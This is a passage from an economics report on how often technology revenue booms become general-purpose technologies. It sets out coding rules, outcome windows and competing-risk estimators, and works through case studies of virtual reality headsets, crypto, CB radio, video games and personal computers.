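Coders should check for "general-purpose" first, because a technology that has almost disappeared, such as the three-masted sailing ship, can still qualify for what it made possible. The second outcome has to include a few products, such as felt-tipped pens, that every industry buys but hardly any invention depends on. *Generative AI* (2026), by Baily and colleagues, draws a similar line between the light bulb, whose effect on growth fades once everyone has one, and the electric dynamo, which kept leading to new applications. Coders should also record why a boom is undecided, because waiting will resolve cases that are too recent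 to judge but not those whose records are lost.

The broad definition needs thresholds specific enough for a search to show that a technology failed to meet them. One version would require regular use by businesses in at least half of the country's main industry groups, continued improvement in cost or performance after the boom, and, in at least three other industries, inventions that would not work or be profitable without the technology. These numbers are judgements, like those in the entry rule. Setting them before anyone looks at the cases matters most.

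The narrow definition in the literature is a list of technologies, so it can't be used to classify a new case. Coders could instead add two requirements to the broad definition. The technology must have many different uses, and most of the industries that adopted it must have reorganised their work around it, as factories did for electric motors. Railways fail the first requirement, and lasers fail the second. The internal combustion engine might pass both, which would make this rule slightly wider than the usual short list. Coders then classify every boom under each definition, and the researcher reports both rates.

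At least two people should code each boom independently. Someone else should prepare the evidence, remove all figures for sales, share prices and company values, and spend about the same effort on each case. Otherwise the coders will see far more evidence of what electricity made possible than of what a forgotten product did. An economist's description of a technology as general-purpose should not count as evidence, because the coding would then depend on the disputed lists again.

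This precaution does little for electricity, which anyone would recognise without its sales figures. It works best for the obscure booms, which make up most of the sample.

The researcher should also keep the original verdicts when the coders disagree. Suppose two coders each accept eight of the 80 booms as general-purpose, and six of those booms are the same. The coders agree on 76 of the 80 booms, or 95%, but most of those are obvious failures. They agree on only six of the ten booms that either coder accepted. The success rate is 7.5% if both have to accept a boom and 12.5% if one is enough. If the coders talked until they agreed on eight, the published rate would be 10% and readers wouldn't know that the coders had disagreed.

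### Why revenue cannot count as success

Coders must not see the sales figures because sales already determined which booms entered the sample. If high sales also count as evidence of success, the researcher is partly using the same fact twice. In the extreme case, a researcher who defined success as sales of at least 0.01% of GDP would find that every boom had succeeded, because the entry rule already requires that level of sales.

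A less obvious version is to call a boom successful if its sales are still growing ten years later. Suppose this is true of 24 of the 80 booms, including six of the eight that became general-purpose. The success rate appears to be 30%, but that figure measures how often sales keep growing. It includes 18 products that stayed in one part of the economy, and it misses two general-purpose technologies whose sales stopped growing, perhaps because their prices fell as fast as their use spread.

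Companies with soaring sales hire more people and file more patents, so job postings and patent counts can also rise during a boom that leads to little. Coders should therefore give more weight to how evenly jobs or inventions are spread across industries than to how many there are. For the same reason, they should measure use by the share of businesses or households that rely on a technology, not by how much they spend on it.

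After the coders have submitted their verdicts, the researcher can add the sales figures back and check whether larger or longer booms succeeded more often. If revenue had influenced the verdicts, larger booms would have looked more successful even if they were not.

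## How long to wait before judging

With a longer outcome window, coders must leave a slow boom undecided for longer before they can count it as a failure. Past successes are the best guide to how long the window should be, but the time they took varies greatly with the year from which we start counting.

### How long past successes took

Steam was the slowest. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, shows that steam engines in Britain did not match water wheels in total power until 1830. By 1870 steam supplied about nine times as much power as water, yet almost half of that steam power went to mines and cotton mills. High-pressure engines needed less than half as much coal as Watt's, but textile mills could not use them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine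 and the main effect on productivity at about 80 years. In the version published a year later, Crafts (2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after the invention. Both figures fit his estimates that steam added most to growth between 1850 and 1870.

Electricity took about half as long to transform American factories. A factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Edison began selling it (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving factory machinery. They took roughly two more decades to reach half (David 1990), and by 1929 their share was 78%.

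Computers took a similar time, becoming general-purpose at some point between 1950 and 1990, as Bekar and colleagues noted.

To make the starting point less subjective, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of a technology's era to the year when its share reaches 1% in the median industry. They measure electricity's share of power and information technology's share of capital equipment. This gives 1894 for electricity, 12 years after Edison started selling power, and 1971 for information technology, almost two decades after mainframe computers were used to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

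Most of these lags are measured from an invention or a first sale, but the outcome window starts when a technology passes the entry rule. Nobody seems to have checked these technologies' early sales against that rule, so the boom dates below are rough guesses, based where possible on growth in equipment.

| Technology | Commercial start | Likely revenue boom | Wide use | Years from boom to wide use |
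| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engines in British industry | Before 1760 | None clear | After 1850 | Unknown |
| British railways | 1830 | 1830s | Early 1850s | About 20 |
| Electric power in American factories | 1882 | 1890s | About 1919 | About 25 |
| Computers in the United States | Early 1950s | 1950s or 1960s | By 1990 | Up to 40 |

The railway date is fairly certain. Crafts estimates that railway capital per worker grew by almost 23% a year between 1830 and 1850, and the main routes were in place by the early 1850s. Devine reports that American factories had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors in 1889. If such motors supplied even 2% of factory power in 1899, they would have provided about 197,000 horsepower, 13 times as much. The date for computers is the least certain.

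Steam engines in factories and mines may never have had a revenue boom. Their total power rose nearly thirteenfold between 1830 and 1870, but that is 6.6% a year, far below the pace the entry rule requires. Steam's well-known 80-year lag is a poor guide to the outcome window because steam might not have entered the sample.

Larger studies measure a different lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. Both lags start at invention, before the outcome window opens, and end when a country adopts the technology, before most of its industries depend on it.

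It is safer to use the same window for old and new booms, because a technology can arrive sooner and still take decades to reach every industry. The evidence for a shorter window for recent booms is mixed. Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster, and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, points out that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam had. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found that information technology spread through American industry more slowly than electricity, and was still spreading when they wrote.

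### Why the benefits come late

A new technology often achieves little until businesses change the way they work. The first electric motors in factories turned the same overhead shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The machines and floor layout stayed the same, so the factory gained little beyond a cheaper or more convenient source of power. Larger gains came when manufacturers gave machines their own motors and rearranged production.

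*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how these changes distort productivity figures. Companies spend money and staff time on training, new software and new ways of working. Official statistics include the costs but mostly leave out the value of what the companies have built.

Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. Their company moves ten of them to redesigning production around a new technology, and output falls to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they finish the redesign, they return to their old jobs and output rises to $12 million. Productivity seems to have risen by a third, but part of the increase is a return on the earlier work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

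The hidden investment can be large. In a later version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, once hidden investment related to computer hardware and software was counted, American productivity was 11.3% higher than official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They infer this investment from share prices. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets that its accounts leave out. During a bubble, this method could count investors' excitement as useful reorganisation.

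A dip in productivity does not show that success will follow, because companies can also spend heavily on changes that never pay off. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) describes research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health technology workers were more likely to cut their costs, but only after several years. Six years after adoption, hospitals without such workers nearby still had much higher costs and little benefit. In the early years, a coder could not have used productivity figures alone to predict which hospitals would gain.

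Poor productivity in the first decade should therefore not count for or against a boom. The J-curve supports waiting longer before judging, but no longer than the outcome window allows.

### Short windows and long ones

A short window counts slow successes as failures. Suppose two of the eight successes among the 80 invented booms met the definition within ten years, five within 20 and all eight within 40. The success rate is then 2.5%, about 6% or 10%, depending only on the window.

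A long window excludes recent booms. A count made in 2026 with a 40-year window can include only booms that began by 1986. That leaves out internet access, smartphones and AI, and much of what remains is manufactured goods. The researcher has to exclude even the recent booms that have already succeeded, because counting them but not the undecided booms from the same years would inflate the base rate.

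Forty years is long enough for the three booms with dates in the table, so it is a reasonable main window, with 20 years as a check. But this choice is based on a few technologies that we know succeeded. A technology that needed 60 years after its boom would be counted as a failure, and we can't rule out that some took that long.

### What the undecided cases could do to the rate

A researcher who keeps the recent booms has to decide how to count the undecided ones. Suppose that, of 20 booms, three have succeeded, nine have failed and eight are undecided.

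| Treatment of the eight undecided booms | Calculation | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eventually fail | 3/20 | 15% |
| Drop them | 3/12 | 25% |
| All eventually succeed | 11/20 | 55% |

The first and last rows are bounds. The eventual success rate for these 20 booms will be between 15% and 55%, whatever happens to the eight undecided cases. The range is wide but worth reporting because it requires no assumption about those cases. It does not include the separate uncertainty from having only 20 booms.

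The middle figure of 25% is correct only if the eight undecided booms succeed as often as the decided ones did, which would mean two successes. This is unlikely if successes and failures take different lengths of time to become clear.

Suppose that 200 booms began in the same year and that 30 of them, or 15%, will eventually succeed. Some years later, coders can recognise 12 of the 30 successes and 119 of the 170 failures. If the researcher drops the 69 booms that are still undecided, the success rate is 12 out of 131, or 9%. This is too low because 18 of the 69 dropped booms, or 26%, will eventually succeed.

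Dropping undecided booms makes the success rate too high if successes can be recognised sooner than failures. If coders can recognise 21 of 30 successes but only 68 of 170 failures, dropping the other 111 booms gives a rate of 24%. The true rate is 15%, because only nine of the undecided booms, or 8%, will succeed.

Technologies that fail may be identifiable either before or after those that succeed. A fad can collapse within five years, long before a useful technology has spread through the economy. But a product that keeps selling in one industry could still spread, so under the coding rule it can count as a failure only when the window closes. Dropping undecided cases therefore tends to make the rate too low if most failures collapse, and too high if most settle into one industry.

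### Two outcomes that compete

A better method uses the age at which each boom's outcome became clear. Statisticians call success and failure competing outcomes because a boom that has failed for good can no longer succeed. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978, gives the chance of each outcome by a given age and can include booms that are still too young to judge.

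At each age when a boom succeeds, the researcher adds this amount to the success rate:

share of booms still undecided just before that age × (successes at that age ÷ booms followed to that age)

The booms "followed to that age" are those that reached it with their outcome still undecided. A boom that is 12 years old today helps to estimate what happens at five and ten years but not at 20.

Here are possible ages for the same 20 booms:

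| Age in years | Booms followed | Succeed | Fail | Estimated share undecided just before | Added to success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 56% | 7 points |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 42% | 21 points |

Five of the 20 booms fail at age five, which leaves an estimated 75% undecided. Three of the remaining 15 have not yet reached age ten, so the next row has 12. A quarter of those fail, which reduces the undecided share to three-quarters of 75%, or 56%. At age 20 one boom in eight succeeds, so the estimated share that succeeds is an eighth of 56%, or 7%. At age 30 half of the four remaining booms succeed, which adds half of the 42% still undecided, or 21%.

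The estimated chance of success within 30 years is 28%. Dropping the undecided cases gives 25%, which is lower because failures came sooner in this example. Another 21% are still undecided at 30 years, so the eventual rate could be from 28% to 49%.

The more familiar Kaplan–Meier estimator would give a success rate of 56%, twice the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Applying it to success would mean removing failed booms from the calculation in the same way as booms that are too young. One of eight booms succeeds at age 20, and two of the four still in the calculation succeed at age 30, so the estimated share that has not succeeded is 7/8 × 2/4, or 44%, which leaves 56% that has.

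The error comes from treating failed booms as if they could still succeed. Removing the young booms is reasonable, since they may still succeed at age 20 or 30. Removing the failures in the same way implies that half of those still without success would also have succeeded at 30, although they had collapsed years before. The same method puts the chance of failure at 51%, so the chances of success and failure add up to 107%, which is impossible.

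The Aalen–Johansen estimator has weaknesses too. Most of the 28% comes from the two booms that succeeded at age 30. If only one of them had succeeded, the estimate would be 18%. The estimator also relies on today's young booms behaving as older ones did at the same age. That assumption would fail for booms whose records have been lost, so the researcher should handle those separately. For successes without an exact date, such as the computer, the researcher should repeat the calculation with an early date and a late one.

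### The chance that one undecided boom succeeds

People usually want to know about one particular boom rather than the whole sample. For an undecided boom of age t, the chance of eventual success is:

pS / (pS + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate of eventual success. At age t, S is the share of eventual successes that coders have not yet recognised, and F is the share of eventual failures that they have not yet declared failures.

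The formula is based on the booms still undecided at that age. Those that will succeed make up pS of all booms and those that will fail make up (1 − p)F, so the chance of success is the first share divided by the sum of the two. With p = 0.15, S = 0.6 and F = 0.3, the chance is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.255), or 26%. This matches the earlier example of 200 booms, where 18 of the 69 undecided ones went on to succeed.

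Having lasted this long raises a boom's chances only if failures usually show sooner than successes. These invented values keep the base rate at 15% and change only the timing:

| Stage of the boom | S | F | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just entered the sample | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Many failures have already collapsed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Most successes have already shown | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8% |
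| Window almost closed | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2% |

By the last row, nearly every technology that was going to succeed has done so, while many products are still selling steadily in one industry. A boom still undecided at that point is probably one of those products, even if its sales are healthy.

Histories of famous technologies can help estimate S, but they contain no information about F. To estimate F, the researcher needs the failure dates of forgotten booms, from a sample old enough for most outcomes to be clear.

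The base rate must also come from a calculation that does not already assume how the undecided booms turn out. The 15% in the first row of the table of bounds should not be used to estimate their chance of success, because it assumes that all eight fail. With the same S and F, a base rate of 10% gives an undecided boom an 18% chance of success, and a base rate of 25% gives it a 40% chance.

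## Classifying virtual reality and crypto

Virtual reality and crypto have both attracted large sums of money, but neither has changed most industries. In the 2019 job postings, blockchain ranked ninth and virtual reality tenth among 16 technologies by how widely their research jobs had spread. A researcher has to check whether each technology's sales ever met the entry rule before asking how it will turn out. Crypto's sales did, but virtual reality's probably did not.

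### The first wave of virtual reality

In the early 1990s, virtual reality consisted of arcade machines and expensive laboratory equipment, and the press covered it heavily. The best-selling product of the period was probably Nintendo's Virtual Boy of 1995, which showed games in 3D but did not track the player's head. Nintendo sold about 770,000 and discontinued it within a year.

At the American launch price of $180, those sales come to about $139 million. The entry rule's threshold of 0.01% of American GDP was about $760 million in 1995. To reach it, arcades and laboratories would have had to spend more than four times as much as Nintendo's customers, in a single year and in one country, which is very unlikely. The first wave failed commercially, but its revenue was too small to count as a boom, so it stays out of the sample.

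### Did headset sales ever boom?

The second wave began in 2016, when Facebook's Oculus, HTC and Sony started selling headsets to consumers. It peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, thanks mainly to the Quest 2, a headset from Facebook (now Meta) that needed no separate computer.

*Do Consumers Still Dream of the Metaverse?* (Arnold, 2023) reports that Americans spent just over $3 billion on headsets and glasses in 2021 and 2022 together, with spending 12% lower in 2022 than in 2021. That implies about $1.6 billion in 2021, below that year's threshold of about $2.4 billion. Other figures from the same research firm, NPD (now Circana), are lower. Silicon UK's *VR Headset US Sales Decline, Says NPD* gives $1.1 billion for 2022 up to early December, and Top Class Actions' *VR headset, augmented reality glasses sales overview* reports a fall of nearly 40% in 2023, to $664 million.

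These totals leave out games, other software and headsets that businesses bought directly. Americans would have had to spend about $800 million more on those in 2021 to reach the threshold. The research firm Omdia forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $2.3 billion a year on virtual reality content by 2028, GamesIndustry.biz reports, so $800 million in one country seven years earlier looks too high.

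Meta's accounts support the same conclusion. Meta (2022) reported that revenue at Reality Labs, its division for headsets, smart glasses and their software, rose from $501 million in 2019 to $2.27 billion in 2021. This easily meets the growth condition. But the 2021 figure is worldwide, and it would have fallen just short of the American threshold even if every customer had been American.

| Year | Headsets worldwide (millions) | Reality Labs revenue ($ billion) | Reality Labs operating loss ($ billion) |
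| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | – | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | – | 1.14 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 11.1 | 2.27 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 8.8 | 2.16 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 7.7 | 1.90 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 2.15 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 6.3 | 2.21 | 19.2 |

The financial figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Meta's results for 2023, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026). The headset column is rougher because it joins two series. Its first two numbers are based on IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from Omdia data in Jijiashvili's *Reality check for VR* (2024). The 2025 number is calculated from the percentage changes in Omdia's *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth From 2027* (2026).

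Research firms disagree on whether headset volumes rose or fell in 2024. Digital Trends reports that Omdia's count fell by 10% and Counterpoint's by 12%, while IDC's *Growth Expected to Pause for AR/VR Headsets* (2025) reports that shipments rose by 10%. Even by IDC's figures, 2024 was well below the 2021 peak.

Over the seven years in the table, Reality Labs lost $88 billion on revenue of about $12 billion. An entry rule based on investment would have easily admitted virtual reality, although revenue covered only about an eighth of Meta's spending on the division. That revenue also overstates what headsets earned, because it includes smart glasses. Shipments of Quest headsets fell by 42.3% in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Smart glasses redefine XR market* (2026), yet the division's revenue rose slightly.

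The pattern continued in 2026. Reality Labs had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter, 6% less than a year earlier. KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, blamed weaker Quest sales. Meta (2026) expects the division to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as the company moves money to AI.

Software and business sales could have been larger than they seem, so a 20% chance that headsets passed the entry rule is reasonable.

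### Headsets at work

Virtual reality has uses outside games. Walmart announced in 2018 that it would send 17,000 headsets to its American stores to train staff. Carmakers such as Ford let designers walk around a full-size virtual car before anyone builds a physical model.

The evidence is strongest in surgery. In a 2002 trial, Neal Seymour and colleagues trained eight of 16 surgical residents on a simulator before all 16 took part in removing a gallbladder. Those eight worked 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors as the others. The trial was small, but it is good evidence for simulation. The simulator used an ordinary screen, so a coder should not count the result as evidence for headsets.

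Several industries therefore use the technology, but the definition requires regular use in at least half of all industries, and inventions that depend on it. Counterpoint said that the business market was doing better than the consumer market but published no numbers. Meta, the largest seller, has since stopped selling Quest headsets for business and closed Horizon Workrooms, its virtual meeting app, according to UploadVR's *Meta CFO*.

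### Three views of the headset's future

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that everyday glasses able to mix digital objects with the physical world "will come through VR first", according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. If he is right, today's headsets are a step toward something much bigger, like the early electric motors that turned old factory shafts, and their sales are weak evidence of what comes next. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but he is also cutting back, and says Meta will release new devices only after major breakthroughs.

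Omdia analyst George Jijiashvili makes the case that virtual reality has failed. Meta spent heavily, improved its headsets and sold them at accessible prices, but most people still did not want one. In Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026), he calls bulky headwear "a tough sell beyond a core enthusiast base". His argument is persuasive because it rules out the usual explanations, high prices and poor hardware. But it is about consumer demand, and steam engines and computers both began with a few specialised users.

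Li is closer to calling the case undecided. She said in January 2026 that people were taking up virtual reality more slowly than glasses and other wearable devices, but that Meta was still building headsets and had "optimism" about them. The coding rule supports her caution, because a technology that people still use has not collapsed, and Omdia counted 23.6 million headsets in active use in 2023.

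Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in late 2024 that the next year would show whether their work was that of "visionaries or a legendary misadventure", and that the phone version of Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, had to break out. UploadVR's *Meta Confirms "Shifting Some" Funding "From Metaverse Toward AI Glasses"* reports that it did not seem to have gained much traction by December 2025. Setting the test in advance was admirable, but it tested only one company's plan and could not show what would happen to headsets in general.

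A better test would classify headsets at the end of 2030. If fewer than 12 million (about half the 2023 number) are in active use by then, coders should record that headsets have collapsed. If American sales of headsets and their software have met the entry rule, the outcome window opens. If neither happens, headsets stay out of the sample. Omdia's forecast suggests that the last result is most likely. Omdia expects shipments of standalone headsets, the main type, to recover to 5 million in 2028, still fewer than in 2025, and only if Apple brings out a cheaper model.

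### If glasses count as well

Whether the virtual reality market is growing or shrinking depends on whether it includes smart glasses. IDC found that combined shipments of headsets and smart glasses grew by 44.4% in 2025, because growth in smart glasses more than made up for the fall in headsets. Omdia reports a fourth yearly decline, but it leaves out AI glasses such as the Ray-Ban Meta, which have speakers, a camera and an assistant but often no display.

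Smart glasses could soon pass the entry rule on their own. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that shipments rose by 167% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* reports that EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, has planned for ten million pairs a year. At an assumed $350 each, those would bring in $3.5 billion worldwide, and Americans would have to buy about six in every seven pairs for the glasses to reach the threshold. After another year or two of growth, a much smaller American share would be enough.

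Those sales still should not count as virtual reality sales, because people buy most smart glasses to take photos, listen to music and talk to an assistant, none of which needs a virtual world. Customers pay for the two products separately and each needs its own equipment, so they should be separate candidates. Combining them as "spatial computing" is a useful check, but a researcher who does so only after glasses begin to sell is using hindsight to avoid counting virtual reality as a failure.

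### Where crypto's revenue comes from

Crypto is easier to include in the sample than virtual reality, but it is harder to judge whether it has become a general-purpose technology. Crypto consists of tokens that people hold and transfer on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Bitcoin, the first, began in 2009.

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, reported revenue of $534 million in 2019 and $7.8 billion in 2021 in its filings. The 2021 figure is more than three times the American threshold for that year, so crypto passed if at least a third of the revenue came from American customers. Crypto may have passed in the 2017 boom, but Coinbase's revenue that year was about $1 billion, according to press reports, or roughly half the threshold at the time. The safe entry date is 2021, so a 40-year outcome window would close in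 2061.

Nearly nine-tenths of Coinbase's revenue in 2021 came from trading fees. Trading declined when prices fell, and revenue dropped to $3.2 billion in 2022 before recovering to $6.6 billion in 2024. The entry rule counts revenue regardless of why customers paid, so a boom driven by speculation qualifies. Such a boom is weak evidence of wider use, however, because the fees mostly come from people exchanging tokens in the hope of a profit.

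Mining revenue is an even worse measure. Miners are the companies and individuals whose computers add new entries to Bitcoin's record, and the network pays them mainly in new coins. It created about 657,000 coins in 2017, worth roughly $2.6 billion at that year's average price of about $4,000. In 2021 it created half as many, but they were worth more than $15 billion because the average price was about $47,000. The higher price raised miners' income sixfold without requiring anyone to use Bitcoin for anything new. Most of that income is also not a payment for a service, so a revenue total should include only the fees users pay to have their transactions recorded.

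### Payments or trading?

Crypto is most likely to reach wider use through stablecoins, tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar each. A company could use them to pay a foreign supplier within minutes, even at night or on a Sunday.

In April 2024, about $2.2 trillion in stablecoins changed hands, according to a tracker that Visa built with the data company Allium. After Visa removed transfers by automated programs and very large traders, $149 billion was left, or about 7%. The remaining volume still includes people moving money between exchanges to buy other tokens.

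The data company Artemis and two investment firms tried to count payments directly by surveying companies that handle them. They found payments running at about $72 billion a year in February 2025, or about 4% of Visa's annualized filtered figure. Roughly half of the payments were between businesses. The survey missed some companies, so the true amount was higher, but trading among crypto holders clearly made up most of the volume.

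Household data show a similar pattern. In the Federal Reserve's yearly survey, 12% of American adults had held or used crypto in 2021 and 7% in 2023. Only about 1% had used it to buy something or make a payment in 2023.

Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, had revenue of about $1.7 billion in 2024, almost all of it interest on the reserves behind its tokens. That revenue can grow without any new users if interest rates rise. Circle also passed on more than $900 million to Coinbase, which recorded the money as its own revenue, so adding the two companies' sales would count it twice.

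Tokenised assets are the other main candidate. Each token records who owns an ordinary asset, such as a share in a government bond fund. The investment company BlackRock launched such a fund in 2024, but some of its largest customers have been crypto firms that use it to back their own tokens. Attempts to use blockchains outside finance have gone badly. IBM and the shipping company Maersk started TradeLens in 2018 to track cargo, and announced its closure in 2022 because too few other companies in the industry had joined fully.

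### Three views of crypto

The best reason to expect more comes from the economists Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans, who argue that blockchains make it cheaper to verify a transaction and to run a marketplace without a powerful company in the middle. Almost every industry has to verify who owns or owes what, so a large fall in that cost could matter nearly everywhere. Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every stock, bond and fund could be tokenised, though his company sells such products. But most businesses already have a bank or a supplier whose records they trust, and TradeLens shows how hard it is to get competitors to share a new set of records.

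Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf of the European Central Bank argued in 2022 that Bitcoin had failed as a means of payment and that people rarely used it for legal transactions. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, argued in its 2025 annual report that stablecoins also fall short as money because different issuers' tokens can trade at different prices, their supply cannot expand easily when payments need it, and criminals can move them without the usual checks. Central banks are defending a system they run, but anyone can check for these specific faults.

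Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller took a position between the two in a February 2025 speech. He thought stablecoins could improve payments, but said they still had to prove their uses and business models. Given the payment figures from that month, this is the most reasonable view.

A coder could classify crypto as a success by the end of 2035 if official surveys find that businesses in at least half of America's main industry groups regularly use stablecoins or other blockchain records, and at least three industries outside finance have inventions that depend on them. Crypto would count as collapsed if the share of American adults who hold or use it stayed below 6%, half the 2021 level, for three years in a row, and business use had also faded. Otherwise the case would remain undecided, possibly until 2061.

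An earlier check, at the end of 2030, is whether stablecoin payments, excluding trading, have reached $860 billion a year. That would be about twelve times the February 2025 rate, and 1% of the roughly $86 trillion that American banks moved in 2024 through the network that handles most wages and bills. Unlike a rise in token prices, this growth would justify a much higher probability that crypto is general-purpose, though it would not prove it.

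### Probabilities instead of labels

A single label would hide most of this uncertainty, so each case should have two probabilities. The first is the probability that it had a revenue boom by the end of 2026. The second is the probability that, if it did, it will meet the broad definition within 40 years. The numbers below are judgements, and another researcher could reasonably double or halve most of the small ones.

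| Unit | Had a revenue boom | Becomes general-purpose if it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headsets since 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| Smart glasses | 35% | 10% |
| Headsets and glasses together | 55% | 12% |
| Bitcoin | 75% | 1% |
| Blockchains, including stablecoins and tokenised assets | Almost 100% | 8% |
| Digital payments, including cards | Almost 100% | 70% |

For blockchains, the formula for undecided booms raises the invented base rate of 10% to about 12%, assuming that a fifth of failures collapse within five years of entry and no successes are apparent by then. The figure in the table is lower because Bitcoin is 17 years old and trading still makes up most blockchain activity. Headsets get an even lower figure because their sales have shrunk and their main seller is scaling back. If the base rate is very different from 10%, all these figures should rise or fall with it.

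Bitcoin alone has almost no chance of becoming a general-purpose technology, since its main use is as an investment and it would have to spread through most industries in some other use. Crypto has a much stronger case if it is counted as part of digital payments, because cards and bank transfers already reach nearly every industry and online shopping depends on them. But the boom in digital payments began decades before Bitcoin, so crypto would no longer be a separate case, and its supporters could claim a success that blockchains did little to produce.

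Blockchains and headsets are the better units for the main count because each is a distinct technology that customers pay for. In that count, blockchains add one boom and 0.08 of a success, while headsets add 0.2 of a boom and 0.01 of a success. Adding blockchains to the invented sample of eight successes among 80 booms leaves the rate at 10.0%. Labelling blockchains a success instead would raise the rate to 11.1%, and labelling them a failure would lower it to 9.9%.

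## A worked estimate and how far it moves

The count below gives a success rate of about 9% for revenue booms, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1% or above 40%. The calculation is this report's own illustration, because nobody seems to have published the data needed for a proper estimate.

The estimate starts with 21 technologies that come readily to mind from histories and news coverage, ranging from British railways to cloud computing. It also includes two open cases, blockchains and virtual reality headsets. It excludes AI because the rate is meant to help judge AI.

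A list drawn up this way favours successes, so the raw success rate will be too high. The estimate therefore includes a correction for failures that nobody thought to list, and the size of that correction is largely a guess.

### Four booms with sales figures

Only four of the 21 technologies have a dated sales figure and enough evidence of growth to pass the entry rule.

British railways earned about £4 million in 1842, according to Grace's Guide's *1842 Railway Facts*. That was roughly 0.8% of British GDP, or 80 times the size threshold. The fastest growth came a little earlier, and track length is a reasonable stand-in for revenue in those years. The Peel Web's *Railway expansion* lists 338 miles of track in 1835 and 1,498 in 1840. Track more than quadrupled, so revenue would have at least tripled unless earnings per mile fell by more than about a third.

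Citizens band (CB) radio, a short-range two-way radio that American drivers used to chat, is the best-documented failure. The US International Trade Commission's *Citizens Band (CB) Radio Transceivers* (1978) shows that imports rose from $44 million in 1973 to $839 million in 1976. American factories shipped another $96 million in 1976, bringing that year's total to $935 million, or 0.05% of GDP.

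Many of those radios did not reach a customer that year. Importers and American factories supplied more than 16 million sets in 1976, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Breaker, Breaker* puts sales in the peak year at just over 11 million. Scaling the dollar total down to match gives about $640 million, still more than three times the threshold. *Breaker, Breaker* dates the peak to 1977, but the USITC and the Monitor's *CB sales regain a steady footing* both put it in 1976. The latter describes a plunge in 1977 and two more years of decline. By the late 1980s Americans were buying fewer than a million sets a year.

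CB radio also shows how easily a search can miss a boom. The $96 million from American factories was only about half the threshold, so a search based on a manufacturing census would have missed it. We have good figures for CB radio partly because its struggling makers asked for tariffs. A product that faded without a trade dispute would have no such report.

In the Video Game History Foundation's podcast episode *Alex Smith Discusses They Create Worlds*, the historian Alex Smith says that home video game sales grew from about $400 million to $2 billion and then to a peak of about $3.2 billion. That peak, in 1983, was about 0.09% of American GDP. Within about two years, sales had fallen to between $100 million and $200 million.

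*Personal Computers*, an industry survey apparently written in 1982, puts the previous year's sales at one million machines and $2 billion, including software and accessories. That revenue was 0.06% of American GDP, so personal computers would pass even if Americans accounted for only a sixth of it. They also clearly pass on growth, since only about 5,000 were sold worldwide in 1975.

| Technology | Sales | Share of GDP | Passes at 0.01% | Passes at 0.1% | Outcome |
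| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British railways | £4 million (1842) | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | General-purpose |
| CB radio | $935 million (1976) | 0.05% | Yes | No | Collapsed |
| Home video games | $3.2 billion (1983) | 0.09% | Yes | No | Settled into one industry |
| Personal computers | $2 billion (1981) | 0.06% | Yes | Yes, by about 1984 | General-purpose |
| Blockchains | $7.8 billion (2021) | 0.03% | Yes | No | Undecided |
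| Virtual reality headsets | $1.6 billion (2021) | 0.007% | Probably not | No | Not counted |

The last two rows use the Coinbase revenue and American headset spending from the previous section. Headsets probably never had a revenue boom, so the calculation excludes them.

Personal computers can pass the strict threshold of 0.1% only with a later figure. In 1984, final sales of all computers in the United States were $42.7 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product* (2024). The strict threshold that year was about $4 billion, so personal computers needed less than a tenth of those sales to pass, which they very likely had.

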